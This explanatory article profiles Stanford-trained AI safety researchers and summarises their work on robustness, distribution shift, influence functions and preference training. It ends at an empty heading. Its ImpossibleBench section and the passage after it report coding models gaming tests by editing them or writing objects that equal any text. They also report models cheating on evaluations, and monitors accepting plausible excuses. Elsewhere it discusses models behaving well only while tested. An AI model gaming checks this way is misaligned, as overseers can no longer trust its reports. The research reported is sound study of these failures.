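# Alignment and safety researchers trained at the Stanford AI Lab

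## Who are these researchers, and what ties them to the Stanford AI Lab?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also deals with misuse, accidents and unreliability. Researchers in this field with doctorates from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) include Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, Aditi Raghunathan, Pang Wei Koh and Eric Mitchell. Steinhardt heads a nonprofit laboratory, Bowman and Mitchell work for the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, and Raghunathan and Koh are university professors.

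Their papers share a few terms. Robustness means that a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs differ from the training data or when someone has chosen them to cause errors. Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Reward hacking is when a model scores well on a measure without doing the task its designers had in mind, which can sometimes happen.

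### The laboratory and its edges

John McCarthy started SAIL in 1963, after he moved to Stanford from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to SAIL's archival record, its researchers worked in the D.C. Power building from 1965 to 1980. Stanford then merged the lab's activities into its Computer Science Department, and reopened the lab in 2004 with Sebastian Thrun as director. All five researchers trained there after it reopened.

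The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) today is a group of professors and their students, and it grants no degrees of its own. Prospective doctoral students apply through computer science admissions, according to the lab's *About Us* page. The professors its staff support include Percy Liang, Christopher Manning, Chelsea Finn, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma. Training at SAIL therefore means earning a doctorate under one of its faculty.

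Steinhardt, Raghunathan and Koh all took computer science doctorates under Liang, whose faculty page, *Percy Liang*, lists both the AI Lab and the Natural Language Processing (NLP) Group among his affiliations. The NLP Group, which studies how computers handle human language, is part of the AI Lab. Bowman's degree is in linguistics, so a count of only computer science degrees would leave him out. His tie to the AI Lab is through Manning and the NLP Group. *Group*, Christopher Potts's list of his former students, names Potts, a linguist, as Bowman's primary advisor and Manning, who has directed the AI Lab, as co-chair. Liang was also one of Bowman's thesis advisors.

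### Five careers

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust learning*, Steinhardt (2018) asked when a learner can still get the right answer even though some of its data are corrupt. His central idea was a property he called resilience. A set of data points is resilient if deleting any small fraction of them moves the average by no more than a fixed distance. If an attacker controls a small share of the data and the remaining honest data are resilient, a learner can safely use the average of any resilient subset that is the same size as the honest data. This works because the two sets share most of their points, and the average of the shared points is close to the average of each set, so the two averages are close to each other. Searching for such a subset can take too long to be practical, so the rest of the thesis develops faster algorithms that work when the data meet stricter statistical conditions.

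After Stanford, Jacob Steinhardt spent time at Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025) and OpenAI before joining the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2024, he and his colleagues launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open-source tools for examining AI systems (SCAI, *Jacob Steinhardt*, 2025). The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as Transluce's chief executive and an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley.

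Raghunathan and Koh stayed closer to the questions of their theses. Very small changes to an input can make a model fail, and Raghunathan (2021), in *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees*, looked for training methods that come with a proof of how much damage such changes can do. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Koh's *Reliable machine learning in the wild* (2022) covers tracing a model's errors back to individual training examples, training models to do well on every subgroup of a population and not just on average, and WILDS, a benchmark that tests models on data from new hospitals, regions and other settings. He is an assistant professor at the University of Washington and a visiting research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Pang Wei Koh*.

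Bowman came to safety later, after a thesis on what language models can do. In *Modeling natural language semantics in learned representations*, Bowman (2016) argued that neural networks can learn to represent the meanings of sentences to a substantial extent. He tested this with entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), first in artificial languages and then with a large new collection of English examples. According to the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he went on to New York University, led an Alignment Research Group there from 2022 to 2024, and is now on long-term leave to work at Anthropic. His group at Anthropic works on alignment and the welfare of AI systems, with a focus on evaluation, according to *Sam Bowman*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

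Mitchell did his doctorate in Finn's group, the IRIS Lab. The lab's *Lab Members* page lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI. The lab gives no graduation years, so 2024 is an estimate based on the dates of his papers with Finn and Manning. His best-known work is direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on human comparisons without first building a separate model to score its answers.

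| Researcher | Supervisor | Doctorate | Post, mid to late 2026 | Main safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | Percy Liang | 2018 | Chief executive, Transluce; associate professor, UC Berkeley | Learning from corrupt data; tools for examining AI systems |
| Sam Bowman | Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning | 2016 | Research group leader, Anthropic; on leave from New York University | Alignment evaluations and audits |
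| Aditi Raghunathan | Percy Liang | 2021 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Robustness with guarantees |
| Pang Wei Koh | Percy Liang | 2022 | Assistant professor, University of Washington | Tracing errors to training data; distribution shift |
| Eric Mitchell | Chelsea Finn | about 2024 | Research scientist, OpenAI | Training on human preferences |

### Other alumni at the AI companies

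Many more SAIL graduates work at the companies that build the leading models, and most of their public work is on making models more capable. Yann Dubois, a former doctoral student of Liang and Hashimoto, is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to his home page (yanndubs). In an interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk (*OpenAI's Yann Dubois*), he discussed post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training, and talked mainly about reliability, efficiency and reasoning. This is general model training, although reliability also matters for safety. Xie's work is also general model training. Another former student of Liang who is now at OpenAI, he gives his topics as synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions over others (*Sang Michael Xie*).

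Ananya Kumar has done both kinds of work. At OpenAI he was a research lead and a core contributor to the reasoning models o1 and o3, and he has since moved to Meta. His doctoral research was on robustness. With Raghunathan, Liang and others he published *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which compared adjusting all of an existing model's parameters for a new task with adjusting only its last layer. Over ten datasets, adjusting all the parameters gave about 2% higher accuracy on data like the training data and about 7% lower accuracy on data unlike it. They argued that this happens because full fine-tuning alters the model's general-purpose features to suit the new examples, which leaves them worse suited to other data.

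Alex Tamkin, who did his Stanford doctorate with Noah Goodman, has worked at Anthropic on the social effects of language models, which is safety work in the broad sense. In 2023 he and his colleagues measured whether a model's advice on loans, housing and similar decisions changed with a person's age, race or gender. Erik Jones, also at Anthropic, has a Stanford master's degree but did his doctorate at Berkeley, which puts him just outside the group. He has worked on safety throughout. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence for language models against deliberate typing errors. By 2025 he was writing with Steinhardt about attackers who split a harmful task between several models, each of which is safe when used alone.

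Archit Sharma, at Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. He was a doctoral student in Finn's group and co-authored DPO, a preference-training method, with Mitchell. Preference training is an alignment method because it moves a model toward what people want from it, but companies also use it to make chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell.

### Concrete problems

Steinhardt helped set the field's agenda while still a student. In June 2016 he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five co-authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. LawZero, another nonprofit safety laboratory, credits him with writing the paper in its profile of him and describes it as the field's foundational research roadmap. The paper's contribution was to restate worries about AI as problems that a machine learning researcher could start on; it reported no experiments.

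"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It sorts them by where the designer goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or one that is right but impractical to check often. Even when the objective is right and easy to check, the system may do harm because its training data is insufficient or poorly chosen. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office.

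- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to a clean floor. Its objective mentions dirt and leaves out vases, and no designer could list everything in an office that matters. One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. The difficulty is to define "change" so that the penalty spares the cleaning itself.
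- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess can switch off its camera, or cover the mess with something opaque. Among other defences, the authors suggested tripwires. A designer deliberately leaves a loophole that a well-behaved system would have no reason to use, and watches for any attempt to use it.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a phone that someone has dropped. It could ask a person about every object, but then it would save nobody any work. The authors proposed studying systems that learn their true reward on only a small share of occasions and must work out the rest from cheaper signals.
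- Safe exploration: the robot has to try out different ways of mopping in order to improve, and it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Practice in simulation helps, as does confining experiments to situations in which a mistake can do little damage.
- Distribution shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. A good system would notice that its surroundings are unfamiliar and act cautiously.

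Steinhardt was working on the last of these himself. In 2016 he and Liang published a method for estimating how often a model errs on new data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. The method requires some assumptions about how the parts of each input relate to one another, but the new data need not resemble the old. On his graduate-student home page, *Jacob Steinhardt*, he described the related aim of giving models "contracts", or guarantees that hold over many kinds of input, so that a user need not know what data a model learned from.

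### Ordinary failures and strange ones

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately uses everyday examples. It argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios tend to make the discussion speculative. Someone who believes that advanced AI could threaten humanity may object that this framing leaves out the main danger. When a robot breaks a vase, the owner sees the damage and complains, and an engineer fixes the defect. A system more capable than the people overseeing it might recognise when it is being tested and behave well until the tests are over, so they would find nothing to fix.

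In his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt described two sides of this disagreement, which he called the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. People who take the Engineering approach study how existing systems fail and expect the worst failures to grow. Those who take the Philosophy approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems, often through thought experiments. Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side, and the essays are partly an account of why he moved.

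Steinhardt's argument rests on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 point that large amounts of a thing can behave in ways that small amounts do not. Enough uranium packed tightly together, for example, sustains a nuclear reaction that a small amount cannot. Steinhardt saw the same pattern in machine learning. As language models were scaled up, they became able to pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt, though no one had designed that ability in. If more such surprises are coming, an engineer who only projects today's failures forward will miss some important future ones. Steinhardt concluded that a consistent engineer should therefore give real weight to thought experiments, including the one about a system that behaves well only during training.

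He also thought that the Philosophy camp undervalued data, and he argued in a separate essay that findings about present models often carry over to much larger ones. So he conceded a good part of the objection without giving up the method of *Concrete Problems*, and he said that no single approach to future risks was satisfactory. The disagreement is about whether the dangerous failures will show up early in some weaker form. Experiments on current models can find the ones that do, but for the rest the essays offer reasons to worry and much less guidance on what to test.

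Bowman, writing from inside Anthropic, also addressed this future in *The Checklist* (2024), which set out what he thought the company, or a developer in a similar position, would have to do for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He presented it as his own opinion and made no commitment on Anthropic's behalf. One of his working assumptions was that AI able to replace people in any remote job, including AI research, is possible and would probably arrive this decade.

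While models are still short of that level, he wrote, a developer must keep its access to frontier models, since its safety research depends on them. It must also protect its models from theft, build tests for dangerous abilities, and get alignment good enough that the first human-level systems can be trusted with useful work. Those systems should then do much of the remaining safety research. The central problems need to be solved before models are broadly superhuman, because after that it may be too late to recover from a major error.

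The requirement to stay at the frontier is the easiest to dispute, because a developer that accepts it can cite safety as a reason to race its competitors. The weakness of leaving research to AI systems is that people would have to judge work they could not fully check. This is the scalable oversight problem described in 2016, applied to scientific results.

### What else may explain these careers

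Stanford deserves only some of the credit, because the five are a selection and other SAIL graduates have mostly gone elsewhere. The IRIS Lab lists fourteen former doctoral students, including Mitchell, at robotics firms, carmakers, start-ups and general AI developers, and none at an organisation devoted to safety.

Funding is another possible tie. Raghunathan held an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, and Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $343,235 over three years for her research at Carnegie Mellon on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a model fail. The funding probably didn't determine her subject, since she joined the fellowship in 2018, the same year her first paper on provable defences, with Steinhardt and Liang, came out. Open Philanthropy files the grant under potential risks from advanced AI,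 while the summary of Raghunathan's thesis mentions self-driving cars, health care and attackers. Robustness research suits both purposes, so a list of funders reveals little about what a researcher is worried about. Her group's other backers include Apple and Google, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*.

Steinhardt had closer ties to Open Philanthropy. He consulted for it part-time as a student, and the Hertz Foundation describes him as a technical advisor to it. He also had his own early interest in AI safety, and published an essay on its long-term and short-term challenges in June 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems*. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* page, he wrote that he works on forecasting and alignment because AI might automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades.

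Shared supervision probably had the most influence on their methods. Steinhardt wrote papers with both Raghunathan and Koh while all three were Liang's students. Liang still lists tracing a model's predictions back to its training data as one of his interests, and this was the subject of the first part of Koh's thesis. The connection has continued since their degrees, and in 2025 Liang, Hashimoto and Steinhardt all contributed to a paper on using AI models to bring out hidden behaviours in other models (ML Anthology, *Steinhardt, Jacob*).

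In *Sam Bowman*, a collection of his forum posts and comments, Bowman wrote that people with doctorates are much stronger than average at most of the skills alignment research needs, but that a doctorate may be nowhere near the ideal way to acquire them. When hiring, he would nearly always prefer someone in the top 10% on two or three of those skills to someone with a world-class record in mathematics competitions but only middling research habits.

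## Can a model's failures be ruled out, measured or traced to their cause?

Liang's group tried several ways of dealing with unreliable models. The most ambitious was to prove that adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs at the centre of Raghunathan's thesis, could not make a model fail. By 2018 researchers had published many defences against such inputs, but stronger attacks had defeated several of the best known. Even a defence that stops every known attack can fail against a new one.

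### Proofs against small changes

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried to end this arms race with a certified defence, a training method that comes with a proof covering every attack up to a stated size. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network and can change each pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount, ε. The attacker succeeds if the network gets any image within that range wrong.

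Calculating the attacker's best move exactly is too slow for training, which would have to repeat the calculation at every step. The methods of the time could take hours for a single image, even on a small network. Researchers usually ran one known attack and trained the network to resist it. But one attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as that attack, and a network trained against it can end up with settings where that attack does poorly and a better one would succeed. Raghunathan and colleagues instead computed an upper bound, a figure that the worst case cannot exceed. Where the upper bound is inaccurate, it makes the network look worse than it is, so training tends to avoid those settings.

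To see how the bound works, take two possible answers and let f(x) be the network's score for the wrong answer minus its score for the right one, given image x. An attack succeeds when it pushes f above zero. If f is a simple weighted sum of the pixels, an attacker can raise it by at most ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of each pixel depends on the rest of the image. The bound therefore uses the steepest that f could be anywhere within the attacker's range:

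f(altered x) ≤ f(x) + ε × (largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ within the range)

Here ‖∇f‖₁ adds up how strongly f responds to each pixel. Finding its largest value is also intractable, so the researchers instead solved an easier problem, a semidefinite program, whose maximum is at least as large. If the resulting bound is still below zero, no attack of that size can change the network's answer for that image.

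They then added the bound to the quantity that training minimises, so the network learns both to recognise images and to be easy to certify. They made this practical by reformulating the semidefinite program. The new form gives a valid bound at every step of training and mostly requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Their network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. The proof guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise the error on those images above 35%. A strong attack raised it to only about 16%, so the true worst-case error is between those two figures. Kolter and Wong, who developed a similar method independently, certified a limit of 26% for a network of the same design and 5.7% for one with four layers.

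Such proofs have been hard to extend to large models. The certified network had one hidden layer of 500 units, or about 400,000 weights, while language models have billions. The time needed for an exact check can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and faster bounds rely on overestimates that can build up from layer to layer. The bounds also depend on how the network was trained. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied theirs to the network that Kolter and Wong had certified at 26%, it gave 93%, which is almost no guarantee. Later in 2018, Raghunathan and the same colleagues published a tighter bound in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained to suit it.

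The other difficulty is specifying what the proof should cover, which a faster computer would not solve. A proof that limits how much each pixel can change does not cover an attacker who rotates the digit. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of ε, since a person can completely reword a harmful request and still be asking for the same thing.

### Accuracy at a new hospital

Moving a model that reads tissue slides to a new hospital introduces another kind of change, because the staining and the scanner may differ. Nobody can state the limits of such a distribution shift in advance, but researchers can measure how it affects accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for measuring this.

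They assembled ten datasets with specialists who had encountered these shifts in their own fields. The data include wildlife photographs, satellite images, product reviews and computer code, and each example is labeled with its source, such as the camera or the reviewer. Some datasets test a model on sources missing from its training data. Others use sources that appear in the training data, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A few combine the two.

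The tumour dataset has about 456,000 images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether each one shows a tumour, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time. A standard model was right on 93.2% of new images from the hospitals it had trained on, but on only 70.3% of images from a hospital not in its training data.

That loss of 22.9 points may overstate the effect of moving to a new hospital, because the two figures come from different images and the new hospital's slides might be harder to read. The researchers could control for this in some of the other datasets. One model scored 49.6% at finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields from regions that were not in its training data, while a model trained on some photographs from those regions scored 63.3%.

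Methods designed to cope with such shifts mostly did not help. On the tumour images, all three methods that the researchers tried scored below ordinary training, at between 59.5% and 68.4%. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where a method that concentrates on the group with the lowest accuracy raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. Average accuracy on the same data was 92%. WILDS cannot show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which they found no appreciable drop.

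On this and similar benchmarks, models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, so a developer could hope to improve the second by improving the first. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that this pattern often comes from averaging. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset, then searched the unfamiliar data for large subsets on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. In the WILDS tumour data, such subsets made up about 25% of the images from one unseen hospital and 40% from another. In a collection of chest X-rays, the subset made up about three quarters of the unfamiliar images, and disorders of the lining of the lungs were more common in it than in the whole collection.

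Anyone who searches for bad subsets will probably find some, so it matters how Salaudeen and colleagues checked theirs. They chose the subsets using one group of models and confirmed the reversal on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the usual pattern. The images that models most often got wrong showed little correlation in either direction, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The subsets varied in size, and in one dataset of drawings and photographs the researchers could find only one containing 6% of the images. Still, a hospital that picks the model with the best average performance may get a worse one for many of its patients.

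### Tracing an error to its training data

When a model fails, an engineer may want to know which training examples were responsible. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but this is far too slow to repeat for a whole dataset. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining.

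Suppose training has found the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples, where the loss L measures how wrong the model is. Now increase the weight of one example, z, by a tiny amount. The parameters shift at the rate

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on z changes as the parameters move. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over all the data curves around θ, and therefore how quickly that loss rises when the parameters shift. Removing z is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in θ is −I(z)/n.

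A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss (z − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12 and H is 2, so the influence is 6. The formula therefore predicts that dropping the 10 changes θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimated change is too small because H is still calculated from all four numbers, so the formula divides 6 by four instead of three. With 1,000 numbers, the same error would be about 0.1%.

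To ask about a particular prediction, Koh and Liang combined this with the gradient of the loss on a test example:

change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that z was helping. The practical obstacle is the size of H, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing its product with a vector directly. They tested the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and retraining after each removal. The predicted changes closely matched the real ones.

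The theory assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom, but neither assumption holds for deep networks. Koh and Liang argued that the estimates were still useful there. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that they were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks, often wrong in deep ones such as the image classifier ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Their accuracy also depended on the network's width and on which test example the researchers picked.

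Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of this fragility still unclear, and in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* they re-examined the procedures for checking the estimates. Retraining the model is a noisy way to check an estimate, because a deep network trained twice on identical data can end up with quite different parameters.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), whose authors include Bowman and Tamkin, extended the method to language models with 810 million or more parameters by using an approximation of H that takes less compute. It checked the estimates against how the finished model would respond to a small further adjustment, which is a less demanding test than full retraining. In the largest models, the most influential texts tended to be related to the query in meaning and not just in wording. These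 models had been through initial training only, so the results concern how a response became possible, not why a finished assistant gives that response rather than another. The models were also smaller than the assistant whose answers the researchers were studying, and influence patterns changed considerably with size.

### Removing the data behind bad behaviour

In 2026, two groups tested whether developers can use these scores to find and fix the data behind unwanted behaviour. Their test case was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

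In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that was half harmless and half bad. When they removed the examples scored as most influential on the unwanted trait and retrained, the trait became substantially weaker in every setting. A known weakness of the method is that scores based on a single test answer tend to pick out training texts with similar words, so they also scored examples against a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for a trait, such as "evil". This gave better results. A simplified version ran about 20 times faster but sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked nothing like the behaviour, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

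In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which every training example was bad. After fine-tuning on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They retrained the model 12 times for each condition, so the influence ranking does seem to be informative. But removing the most influential examples left most of the misalignment in place. Those examples also differed from model to model, and the influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

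Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied a behaviour that developers want, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they either deleted the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most extreme scores or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

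Luo and colleagues then kept the same questions and rewrote the answers. This shifted the behaviour strongly in whichever direction they chose, and more than rewriting random examples did. Rewriting also affected refusals of harmful requests more than deletion did. On one safety benchmark, deleting the examples ranked as most helpful lowered a model's score from 0.841 to 0.825, while rewriting them to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting them to encourage refusal improved safety scores but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

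These findings conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and colleagues removed a share of the data eight times as large as Luo and colleagues did, and their dataset covered a single subject. Luo and colleagues used a more general dataset, so the model may have learned the same thing from the remaining examples. So far, influence scores look like a good way to choose which examples to read or rewrite, but deleting those examples is unlikely to fix a model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

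### Impossible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), part of Raghunathan's recent work at Carnegie Mellon, measured reward hacking among models that write code. Reward hacking, one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", is a failure that can look like success. Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, helped design one of the attacks that Raghunathan used in 2018 to test her certified network.

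A coding benchmark normally gives a model a description of what a program should do, along with automatic tests. A model that passes by finding a way around the tests gets the same score as one that does the work. ImpossibleBench alters the tests so that they contradict the description. In one task, a correct function returns 2, but the altered test requires 3. A solution that follows the description fails the altered tests, so a model that passes them has cheated.

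Zhong and colleagues built the tasks from 103 programming puzzles in the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software in the SWE-bench benchmark. Each task has one version with a single wrong value in its tests and another in which two tests contradict each other. For the software repairs, they threw out any altered test that the known correct repair could pass, or that a model could pass by doing nothing. They told models to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

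These were the rates for software repairs with a single wrong value:

| Model | Released | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 48% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 39% |

On the equivalent puzzles, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. When one test required a single value to equal two different words, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text.

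Some of this behaviour may have a more charitable explanation. Written descriptions of software are often out of date, so a model might reasonably take the tests as the better guide to what the user wants. The effect of the instructions gives this explanation some support. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On software repairs, however, the stricter prompt only reduced its cheating rate from 66% to 54%.

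Letting the models end a task by flagging it for a human worked better. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. With read-only tests, the models did well on ordinary tasks and couldn't edit the tests, but they could still cheat in other ways. Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models check the transcripts for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs, where they sometimes accepted a plausible excuse.

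GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the newest models in the table, came out about 16 months before December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since, so these rates may not hold for current systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* also describes one of the underlying benchmarks as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks during training. Contamination can inflate ordinary scores, but remembering the correct fix would not help a model pass an altered test.

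Newer models still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed models searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the test, and it concluded that asking a model whether it had done anything prohibited is not a reliable check. Every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and AISI thought that training methods mattered as well as raw ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported.

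## Can human preferences be trained into a model directly?

Coding tasks come with tests, but nobody can write an automatic test for most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a summary or advice, so developers rely on people's judgements. People also find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a training signal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Mitchell helped create as a student, does the same with fewer steps.

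### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers.

1. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It gives any answer a score, and training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to earn higher scores. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

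The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores for others may be badly wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem using a fixed "gold standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, then optimised answers to score highly on the second. Pushing that score too high can make the answers worse by the gold standard, which is a form of reward hacking.

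RLHF is also laborious. Developers have to train several models and keep generating text throughout the last step, and the process is often unstable.

### From a reward to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the need for both a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Mitchell were equal first authors, and Stefano Ermon, Manning and Finn supervised. Rafailov derived the method, while Mitchell wrote its first implementation and trained the larger models.

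The derivation begins with the goal of RLHF. Let x be a prompt and y an answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the starting model, known as the reference, gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The reward is r(x, y). RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

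This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, is found by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then dividing by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. π* is the best possible model because the goal can be rearranged into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same.

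Earlier researchers knew this formula, but Z(x) covers far too many possible answers to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward. For a given prompt, the answers whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model have the highest reward.

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, which RLHF already uses to train reward models. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring the winning answer y_w to the losing answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

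P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains can be calculated. Write π_θ for the model with its adjustable parameters θ. Training then minimises the average, over all recorded pairs, of

loss = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

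Suppose β is 0.1, the paper's default, and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer, and about 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The predicted chance that a person picks the preferred answer is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the prediction was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

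Each pair changes the parameters in proportion to how wrong the model's prediction is, here 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, so pairs the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting and found that the model could degenerate.

### Three experiments

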